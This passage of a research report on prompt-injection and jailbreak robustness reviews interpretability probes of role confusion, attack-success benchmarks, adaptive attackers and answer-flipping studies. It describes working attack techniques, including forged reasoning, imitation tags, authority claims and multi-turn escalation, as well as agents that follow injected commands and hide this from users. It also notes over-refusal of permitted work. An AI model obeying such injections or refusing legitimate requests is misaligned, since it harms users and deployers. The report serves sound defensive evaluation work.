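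Ye and colleagues conclude that today's defences work by memorisation. The results fit this conclusion, since models that almost perfectly resisted familiar injections failed to resist an unfamiliar one. But they infer this from the models' behaviour, and a model could also use memorisation and another mechanism to different degrees.

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI make a more direct comparison. They tested five ways of detecting injections from the internal states of two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They calculated AUROC separately for attacks that the model followed and attacks that it didn't.

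| Signal | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained to detect injections | Qwen | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Probe trained to detect injections | Gemma | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Adapted role probe | Qwen | 0.822 | 0.631 |
| Adapted role probe | Gemma | 0.802 | 0.757 |

The injection probe did best on the attacks that the models resisted, and the role probe did best on the attacks that they followed. This is consistent with models mostly resisting the attacks they recognise and following the ones that pass for a more privileged role. The evidence is weak, however, as Gupta and Tembey say of their study as a whole. The successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording, length and type. Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, including 234 of Gemma's 569 successes. They strengthened the attacks by adding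 text that presented the injected instruction as authoritative, and this text could raise the role score by itself.

A model can recognise an attack and still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite a study by Dong and colleagues of 634 Qwen3-8B turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection. In 47% of them, the model mentioned the risk but took no defensive action.

### Is the role signal a cause?

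Attack success rises with Userness and CoTness, but this could happen even if the model never used the signal that the probes measure. Mogford, a professional red-teamer, compares the probes to a thermometer, which predicts who is ill without causing the illness. He reran the forged-reasoning experiments on gpt-oss-20b with a single consumer graphics card, and his results went in the same direction as the originals, though the sizes differed.

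He then tried to change the signal without changing the text. Steering activations along the probe's reasoning direction changed CoTness a great deal but barely affected compliance. Steering along a direction computed from successful and refused attacks, which should have changed compliance if anything could, also had little effect, so his setup was too weak to test whether the signal affects compliance. Next he tried patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another. Replacing the activations of a forgery with those of its plain rewrite cut the success rate from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size reduced it just as much.

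Mogford found two pieces of evidence against the claim that CoTness causes forgeries to succeed. About 95% of the difference between the activations of styled and plain forgeries lay outside the directions that the role probe reads. When he compared only forgeries of the same style, CoTness no longer predicted which would succeed. Neither piece of evidence is strong, because he used just 16 harmful requests and one model, and he draws no conclusion.

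In reply, charlescye agreed that the probe's directions are measurements taken downstream of the real role feature, and said that his own early steering results had not held up. He bases the causal claim on the 1,000 agent trials and an argument from economics. The template serves as an instrument, which varies the perceived role while the command stays fixed. Userness is measured before the command is obeyed, so obedience can't be what causes Userness. Any hidden third factor would have to respond to both real tags and plain-text claims about the speaker, and also affect compliance. He argues that such a factor would be role perception or a part of it.

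An instrument isolates a causal effect only if it affects the outcome solely through the channel under study, and a template could affect compliance in other ways. For instance, a command inside the syntax of a tool call may look like a step the agent has already taken. Ye and colleagues partly address this objection in the original paper. Userness still predicted success after they controlled for the role each template declared, and they estimate that a ten-percentage-point increase in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. But formatting still varied among templates that declared the same role, so the control weakens the objection without eliminating it. The causal case is weaker for forged reasoning, as charlescye concedes, because rewriting a text's style changes many things at once.

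Two later studies intervened on other models and got mixed results. *CounterSteer* (Mark Russinovich, 2026) found that a direction separating user text from tool text causally affected whether gpt-oss-20b followed injected instructions, but not whether Qwen3-30B did. Qwen3-30B is also one of the models in which style outweighed tags, so a model can apparently misread a role without the misreading causing it to obey. All 1,000 agent trials used gpt-oss-20b, the model in which the direction had a causal effect.

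The other study, *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), defines role by authority, regardless of tags. All its probe prompts were user messages. In some, the user asked the model to carry out a command, and in others to summarise a note containing the same command. A probe on two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when Yu and colleagues reversed the link between role and quotation marks after training. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. Small models can therefore represent whether a command is to be followed or only read. This is compatible with role confusion under attack, because the user in these prompts stated plainly what to do with the command and nobody was imitating another speaker.

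They then patched only the part of the activation that lies along the role direction:

$$h' = h + P(h^{D} - h)$$

Here *h* and *h<sup>D</sup>* are the activations from the original run and a second run, and *P* keeps only the component along the role direction. In Qwen's layers 18 to 22, patching in that component switched the model's choice between a weather tool and a calculator in 82–98% of cases, while patching everything else switched it in 4–7%. In layers 8 to 16, patching the role component never switched the choice, although a probe could already detect the role there.

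This is the clearest evidence that something along a role direction can control an action. But the two runs differed in which tool the user wanted, and the request was legitimate in both. If copying the role component also copies the choice of tool, that direction probably carries more than role by the later layers. Yu and colleagues therefore claim only that tool choice is sensitive to the direction. In their separate tests on attacks, directions that worked for one source of outside text mostly failed for another.

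Probing requires access to a model's weights, so Ye and colleagues could attack o4-mini and GPT-5 but could not measure Userness or CoTness inside them. They probed four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the later studies of role signals used open models no larger than that. It is a reasonable guess that closed frontier models share the mechanism, given how forged reasoning worked on them, but this remains untested. The finding still gives developers a target, because a defence that fixes the cause should lower Userness when user-style text appears in a tool message. Fine-tuning on roles may not achieve this, since it can teach models positional shortcuts. Some researchers instead mark every token's embedding with its role.

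### Attention to the text around a request

Adversarial text may work for a simpler reason than role confusion. Many jailbreaks surround a harmful request with other text, such as a role-playing scenario, which may draw the model's attention away from the request so that the request no longer triggers a refusal.

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took harmful requests that each model refused in plain form and put them inside four kinds of jailbreak wrapper and two harmless ones. The jailbreak wrappers pulled attention towards themselves, but equally in runs where the model complied and runs where it refused, so the shift could not predict the outcome. Other summary measures, such as how widely each head spread its attention, could not predict it any better.

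Gautam and colleagues gave each of three models a single wrapped request and sampled 100 replies, some of which complied and some of which refused. A linear probe on the activations during the first ten tokens of the reply predicted whether the model would comply in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, but much less well in Mistral 7B. Completely switching off a few selected attention heads lowered compliance with harmful requests and left harmless behaviour nearly unchanged, whereas turning their output up or down had weak and inconsistent effects. The size of the attention weights *a<sub>ij</sub>* on the wrapper explains little, so it remains an open question what the heads carry from it.

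One signal that Gupta and Tembey tested seems to contradict this, but it measures something different. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention shifts from the trusted instruction to the injected one, separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better than the other signals they tested, with an AUROC of 0.949 on Qwen and 0.887 on Gemma. It also scored successful attacks well above failed ones. However, it uses only heads selected for this shift and reads them at the last token before the reply, while Gautam and colleagues looked at how the tokens of the request attend to the wrapper. The attacks differ too. In an injection, attention can shift away from a trusted task, but in a jailbreak the wrapper and the request come from the same user. Attention may therefore help to detect that an agent is following instructions in a web page and still be useless for predicting whether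 a jailbreak will work on a chatbot. Gupta and Tembey did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and words the injection to avoid it.

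## Measuring resistance by attack success

Role probes require a model's weights, but anyone who can send a model text and see what it does can run an attack test, so outsiders can test closed models too. The result is usually an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. These rates depend on the test as much as on the model. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a rate of 0.5% in one test, while in another, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time.

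### How an attack test is built

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan held to collect attacks on agents. Each of the competition's 41 scenarios specifies a harmless task from the user, a place where the attacker can insert text, and a harmful action the attacker wants the agent to take. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and tries to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

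The 464 participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger. Real attackers usually have to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the participants' success rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. That bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the participants.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had performed the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply kept the attack hidden from the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also stayed hidden, so its published rate is 8.5%. The 16% figure is more relevant to interpretive stability, because an assistant that uploads the password file and then admits it has still leaked the file.

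The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and decide whether to submit the attack for judging. After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. The successes make up 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. They report successes as a share of attempts, which ranges from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

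Language models used as judges can make mistakes, and a text written to fool the target model may also fool the judge. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues therefore checked their successful attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025).

A test of resistance also has to measure whether the model still completes permitted work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test of this kind in Claude Code, its coding agent. Each model received 61 malicious requests and 61 permitted ones that look similar, such as running a network scan, with each request repeated ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 92.4% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.0%, but Sonnet 5 completed 91.6% of the permitted ones, compared with 99.8% for Opus 5. Much of Sonnet 5's apparent advantage may therefore be general reluctance. The malicious instructions in this test came from the user. Anthropic's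 tables on prompt injection list attack success without a matching completion rate, so readers can't tell from them whether a model resists attacks partly by doing less of what its users want.

### Why the number of attempts matters

If every attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The rates come from a Gray Swan benchmark, probably Agent Red Teaming (ART), which Anthropic has since dropped. They rise much more slowly with additional attempts than the formula predicts.

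| Attempts allowed | Measured success | Every scenario at 4.7% | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The third column assumes that all scenarios are equally vulnerable. The last column is an illustration with made-up groups, in which 37% of scenarios never fail and the others fail at about 7.5% per attempt. It matches all three measurements closely. With *m* scenarios that have different probabilities *p<sub>i</sub>*, the expected share that an attacker breaks is

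$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

For a given average *p*, this share is highest when all the *p<sub>i</sub>* are equal. When they differ, many attempts go to resistant scenarios, and breaking a weak scenario twice doesn't raise the share. The measurements therefore suggest that Opus 4.5's vulnerability was concentrated in some scenarios. The share would also rise more slowly if the attacks within a set of attempts were similar, since a scenario that resists one of them will probably resist the others.

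Other models besides the two-group model also fit. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, a scenario would survive 100 attempts about nine times in ten, but at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. So the 37% that survived aren't necessarily safe from a more persistent attacker.

Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on computer use show the same concentration more directly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario. If all the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about nine of them. A developer can investigate a weak scenario only if the test report gives results by scenario as well as the average.

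The number of attempts is useful only if the reader also knows what counted as an attempt and which models were attacked. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), drawing on the International AI Safety Report, gives a success rate of about 50% with ten attempts but names no models, so this rate can't be compared with the 33.6% for Opus 4.5. Even the same text can succeed once and fail the next time, because the model's output is partly random. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

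When no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the reasoning behind the 299 clean tasks in the example requirement gives a general 95% upper bound on *p*:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

In Anthropic's browser test, with additional safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the share of scenarios with a successful attack is 2.3%.

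The trials have to be independent with respect to the question being asked. Two hundred attacks on one scenario provide a lot of evidence about that scenario but little about others. If all 14 computer-use scenarios had survived, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios that the same attacker could break would still have been about 20%, despite 2,800 failed attempts.

### Gray Swan's editions

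Gray Swan and its partners, including the UK AI Security Institute, built a newer benchmark from a second set of scenarios. Anthropic refers to it in its card as the Q1 2026 edition of the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had all worked well across several models. The table gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
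|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers were about 15 times as successful against Sol with one attempt but only 10 times as successful with 15, so even the size of the gap depends on the number of attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, which may include some, so the difference would, if anything, make the rival models look better. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro because participants had attacked it in the competition that supplied the attacks.

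A model's measured attack success rate depends partly on which models the attacks were developed against, because attacks transfer unevenly. In the earlier competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark filled with attacks on weak models would therefore make strong models look almost immune. For the newer edition, Gray Swan selected attacks that transfer between models. This reduces the problem but leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness specific to one model.

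In December 2026, Gray Swan launched a public Frontier Hazard Tracker. According to iAfrica, which relied on TechCrunch's reporting, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest prompt-injection rate, at 2.3% within 15 attacks, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

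Neither article names the edition behind these numbers, and Gray Swan planned to use new scenarios every quarter, so 2.0% in July and 2.3% in December don't show that Opus 5 resists injection better than Argon. Opus 5's rate also can't be compared with Opus 4.5's 33.6% within ten attempts to measure Anthropic's progress, because that figure came from different scenarios and attacks. It can fairly be compared with Opus 4.8's 5.5%, because both models faced the Q1 2026 set. Within the tracker, the gap between Argon and Nemotron is far too large to be due to chance, although filters at a closed model's endpoint could explain part of it if the tracker tests through public endpoints.

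Security expert Bruce Schneier cited the Opus 5 figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He believes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The benchmark supports only the second claim, since no finite set of attacks could prove or disprove a general impossibility.

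### Single prompts and conversations

Cisco, which sells networking and security products, compared attacks made in a single message with attacks made over a conversation. It tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using 30,090 single-turn prompts and 1,456 conversations with 6,986 attacking messages, according to SC Media. Cisco calls the attacks prompt injection, but many were attempts to make a model produce content such as hate speech, which count as jailbreaks in this report.

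| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The ranking changes between the two columns. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, did worst on single prompts but much better than Gemini 3 Pro in conversations. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that another Amazon model, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate, about 8%, despite a relatively high single-turn rate. A customer who chose a chatbot model by its single-turn score could easily have picked one that was less resistant in conversations.

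Some of these differences are within the margin of error. Cisco ran about 97 conversations per model on average, which gives a margin of roughly eight percentage points for rates like those of GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. We can't reliably tell from this study which of these two is more robust in conversation.

Gradual persuasion may also explain less of the higher multi-turn rates than it appears to, because longer conversations give the attacker more attempts. An average conversation contained nearly five attacking messages. If each had independently succeeded at Opus 4.6's single-turn rate of 3.6%, about 16% of conversations would have ended in success, almost exactly what Cisco measured. The same calculation predicts 62% for Gemini 3 Pro, not far below the actual 73%, but only 12% for GPT-5.4, half the actual rate. These estimates are rough because the two parts of the study used different prompts.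 They suggest that extra attempts explain most of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn rates for some models, while for others the build-up itself may help the attacker. The single-message check described earlier would help distinguish these two effects.

Turning on reasoning mode cut Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security notes that the mode is off by default, so users who never change the setting get the more vulnerable version. But in Anthropic's browser test, reasoning raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%. A published rate therefore applies to one configuration of a model and has to be measured again for others.

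Cisco proposes three rules for developers and for organisations that deploy models:

- Publish multi-turn success rates for every release, broken down by attack strategy, such as role-play or splitting a request into harmless-looking parts.
- Hold a release for review if its rate rises by more than three percentage points for any of the most successful attack techniques or content types.
- Review a model by hand if its single-turn and multi-turn rates differ by more than 15 points.

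The first rule would make results easier to interpret with little extra work. The three-point limit would need much larger samples than Cisco used. If Cisco had divided each model's roughly 2,006 single prompts equally among ten techniques, a rate of 30% for one technique would have a margin of error of more than six points, so an unchanged model could fail the check by chance. The 15-point rule flagged eight of the 15 models. But it measures inconsistency rather than danger, so a model would pass if 60% of attacks succeeded in both settings.

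### The cost of a jailbreak

An attacker may care more about the cost of a working attack than about the success rate. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated this cost for four models. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once* (2026), defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biological or cyber attacks. Such an attack can be reused, so its cost matters more than the cost of one forbidden answer.

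FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. It then ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones against each model. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,200.

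The last figure is a limit that depends on how long FAR.AI searched. If the whole failed search cost $14,200 and each of the *n* attacks had the same chance of working, the 3/*n* rule puts that chance below 3/*n*. An attacker would then need more than *n*/3 attacks on average, which would cost more than about $4,700, still 17 times the price for Gemini. The random attacks lead to a similar conclusion. They produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 on Gemini, but none in 1,000 on the other two models, which puts the upper bound on their success rate at 0.3%.

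FAR.AI warns that these costs assume an attacker with its own tools, and that it did not assess how useful the forbidden answers would have been. It also tested models together with their safeguards, and attributes the best results to several independent layers of protection. Its ranking is therefore much better evidence of whether a criminal can get an answer from a product than of whether the underlying model interprets a disguised request correctly.

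Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published the *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, Version 1.0, which defines attacks that any frontier model should withstand, all from known classes for which defences already exist. Failing the standard is strong evidence of weak protection, but passing is little evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker, because Version 1.0 deliberately leaves out the more complex and resource-intensive dynamic attacks.

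### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

A fixed set of attacks becomes an unreliable measure of resistance as soon as developers can train on it, because a model can then score well by memorising the attacks. Even if no one trains on the test, its attacks may resemble those the developer planned for. An adaptive attack avoids this problem because the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it works.

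Nasr and colleagues took 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and tested each one with a program that proposed attacks, scored them by how the defended model responded, and repeatedly used the most promising to write new ones. Some versions used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the attacks. The success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, it rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%. Against two methods that mark or repeat the trusted instructions in the prompt, it rose from as little as 1% to over 95%.

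Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a subset of scenarios, the participants together broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the humans because it pools all their attempts, but it still means that an automated attack's failure is weak evidence that a defence works.

These experiments date from October 2025 and used models that are now old, so the percentages don't describe current systems, but the argument about method still applies. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and say that a defence shouldn't count as secure if such an attacker can break it with a day of computing on a GPU cluster. They also stress that testing can never prove a defence robust. When an attack fails, the strength of that evidence depends on how much effort went into the attack.

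Developers have since adopted adaptive tests. OpenAI tests its models with an automated attacker it built, and Anthropic, citing Nasr and colleagues, uses Gray Swan's attacker, Shade. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade had 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning, compared with 7.03% against Opus 4.8. At least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios for Opus 5, compared with 23 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's success rate was therefore about twelve times as high by attempt, but less than twice as high by scenario. The scenario rate matters more against a persistent attacker, who can keep trying until an attempt succeeds.

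This coding test is also less adaptive than it appears. Gray Swan optimised the attacker on the same scenarios but against earlier models, and Anthropic then transferred it to Opus 5. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic was still setting up a public bug bounty that would allow this when it released the model.

The browser test shows how far a model's results can vary between tests. Professional attackers made ten attempts in each of its 129 environments. Without added safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. On Gray Swan's fixed Q1 2026 benchmark, Mythos 5 had been the more resistant model, with an attack success rate of 2.6% compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5. That benchmark would have misled a company choosing between the two for a web-browsing assistant.

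The attacks people invent in these contests also support the account of role confusion. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attempts into 27 strategies, and fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. Attacks with imitation tags and delimiters were among the most effective against both the GPT and Claude models. The differences between strategies were small, and the comparison was not controlled because participants chose their own methods. But the results suggest that fake reasoning, which Ye and colleagues used against OpenAI's closed models, also works on Claude.

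### Who runs the tests and who pays

Gray Swan advertises private attack testing and safety training for AI developers on its page *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. The company names Anthropic and OpenAI among its users in its *Latest News*. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. Gray Swan says it pays for its tracker's public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

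The results don't suggest crude favouritism. OpenAI's models did much worse than Anthropic's in the Q1 2026 edition, and Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection in a tracker for which Nvidia had helped develop 12 new benchmarks. Data sharing is a more serious concern. After the competition, Gray Swan gave participating developers the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. This helps them fix weaknesses, but it also lets them train on the style of attack likely to appear in the next edition. New scenarios reduce that advantage but don't remove it, because the same attackers may keep using the same tricks.

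Developers also choose what to publish. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies and found that the companies used different tests. For example, Anthropic reported ART, Shade and its browser test for Opus 4.8, while OpenAI reported an internal evaluation of connectors for GPT-5.5. Buyers can use each company's figures to track progress across its own models, but not to compare companies.

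Companies that sell protection have the opposite incentive, since high attack success rates help their business. Cisco concluded from its study that security has to come from outside the model, including from runtime guardrails. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), from the safety company Alice, found that every frontier model it tested failed most of the 147 adversarial workplace scenarios. Those failure rates are far higher than the 2.0% for Opus 5. Both results could be correct, because a different mix of scenarios or a looser definition of failure can change a rate enormously.

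FAR.AI has no product to sell in this market, and it showed each company it tested the findings before publishing them. It did not disclose in its announcement who funded the leaderboard. Government institutes are in the best position to check the commercial rankings. Gray Swan gave the full competition data to the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which NIST lists as a partner in the research. Everyone else can download the test software and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, none of which succeeded against a closed model.

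## Measuring consistency of meaning and answers

Attack tests record only the failures that an attacker wants. Models also change their answers when an honest user rewords a question or asks "are you sure?", and consistency tests measure these changes whether or not they cause harm. These tests are easy to run because they require no skilled attackers, only pairs of inputs that should produce the same result, though it is hard to decide which pairs qualify.

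### Rewording

In *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift*, Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters (2025) wrote paraphrases of prompts for ten tasks, with five sets per task and 15 versions in each set. To keep the meaning constant within a set, they read the prompts themselves, filtered them with rules about syntax, and required the prompts' sentence embeddings to be close together. A sentence embedding is one vector for a whole text, computed by a separate model that places texts with similar meanings near each other.

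They scored the replies with embeddings too. If *y<sub>i</sub>* and *y<sub>j</sub>* are the replies to two versions of a prompt and *s* gives a reply's embedding, the drift between them is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{s(y_i)\cdot s(y_j)}{\lVert s(y_i)\rVert\,\lVert s(y_j)\rVert}$$

Drift is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Average drift ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.65 for GPT-Neo, a small model from 2021. All the models are old, and the scores are hard to interpret because some of the replies were generated at a setting that makes the choice of tokens very random. At that setting, even two replies to an identical prompt would differ. The method can't separate this ordinary variation from the effect of rewording, because it defines the drift between a prompt and itself as zero.

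*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite each of 12,000 instructions ten times. Two rewrites paraphrased the instruction, two surrounded it with irrelevant text, two changed its style (to that of a legal contract, for example), two made it vaguer, and two added typing errors. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 versions, including the originals, and Grok 4 Fast marked each answer from 1 to 100, with accuracy and relevance counting for more than half of the mark. An instruction's sensitivity is the standard deviation of its 11 marks.

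The claim here that all versions mean the same relies on the rewriting model having followed its instruction to keep the task unchanged. Some rewrites probably did change the task. For example, asking for "roughly" 500 words "if applicable" is different from asking for 500 words. The marking model compared every answer with the original instruction, so an answer that faithfully followed the vaguer version could lose marks.

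Xie and colleagues also measured how far each kind of rewrite moved the instruction's embedding. Typing errors moved it most, by 0.36 on average, and vagueness moved it least, by 0.07, even though vagueness changes what the user wants and a typing error usually doesn't. Embedding distance is therefore a poor test of whether two prompts mean the same thing. This also weakens the drift study, which used embeddings both to accept paraphrases and to score replies.

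Xie and colleagues mainly found that instructions with higher average marks also had more consistent marks, which they call a scaling law. Part of this relationship must come from the limits of the marking scale. If 11 marks between 1 and 100 average 95, their standard deviation cannot exceed about 22, but if they average 60, it can reach about 49. The marking model also received all 11 answers at once and was told to use the whole scale and to give different marks for even subtle differences, so some spread would appear even among 11 equally good answers. Marking 11 answers to one unchanged instruction would show how large that spread is.

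They then made prompts more specific by adding technical terms and explicit directions. For example, they changed a request for a function that sorts a list to name the QuickSort algorithm. The new request leaves less open, so the answers agree more. For programming tasks, the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average mark rose from 77 to 83. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell by about half, but the average mark dropped from 79 to 73. When an instruction has several reasonable readings, variation in the answers can reflect the instruction as much as the model.

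### Framing

Other changes alter only the social cues around the task. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, gave five open-weight models pairs of harmless but contradictory instructions, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces it. With nothing added, the models tried to follow both in 75–97% of cases. The researchers then put one of 400 short phrases before the second instruction and recorded which instruction the model followed.

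The ten strongest phrases made the models follow the second instruction 74–85% of the time, while the ten weakest did so less than 11% of the time. The strongest kinds were claims to a rank such as system administrator, appeals to the user's past patience, and orders to give that instruction priority. Because any added text might have an effect, Geng and colleagues also inserted nonsense of similar length. Compared with the nonsense, meaningful phrases raised compliance with the second instruction by 43% to 233%, depending on the model.

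This test comes closer to measuring interpretive stability than the rewording studies do, because it measures which instruction the model follows. But both instructions came from the same user, who is entitled to choose between them. A stable model should respect "Make this the sole focus", which is a legitimate choice, but give no extra weight to "As your system administrator", which claims an authority that a user message doesn't have. The averages combine both kinds of framing, and Geng and colleagues say that susceptibility to framing is not necessarily a flaw.

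### Pressure without evidence

A flip is a change of answer after a challenge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) summarises an early experiment by Laban and colleagues in which ten models flipped an average of 46% of their answers across seven classification tasks when asked only "are you sure?" The question contains no information about the answer, so it should at most prompt the model to check its work.

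*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) challenged models' answers repeatedly over nine turns. On mathematics questions, "You are wrong" lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 41.0% to as low as 29.1%. When 500 of the questions were repeated without any challenge, accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points, so the challenge caused most of the loss. Both Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano, the other main model tested, are weak by current standards.

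They describe the process with two probabilities per turn. A model leaves a right answer for a wrong one with probability *p<sub>TF</sub>* and makes the opposite change with probability *p<sub>FT</sub>*. If these stay constant, accuracy settles at

$$\text{Acc}_\infty = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF}+p_{FT}}$$

If a model abandons 6% of its right answers and corrects 4% of its wrong ones at each turn, its accuracy will approach 40% whether it starts at 90% or at 10%. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose under pressure from about 10% to about 12%. He et al. suggest that such random switching could produce this rise, so it isn't good evidence that the model corrected itself.

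### Arguments for wrong answers

Bare disagreement and a bad argument may change an answer for different reasons. To study arguments alone, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, used a test with two stages. First, they ordered a model to argue for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, in one, three, five or ten sentences. Then, in a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, it read the argument and answered again. With *a*\* as the right answer, the flip rate is

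$$\Pr(\text{second answer} \neq a^{*} \mid \text{first answer} = a^{*})$$

The 2,052 questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The table gives flip rates averaged over all four argument lengths, with and without a note attributing the argument to the model itself. The last two columns compare the model's own ten-sentence arguments with MAXFLIP, a set containing the most effective argument for each question.

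| Model | Anonymous argument | Attributed to the model | Ten sentences, anonymous | MAXFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | 96.8% | 99.9% |
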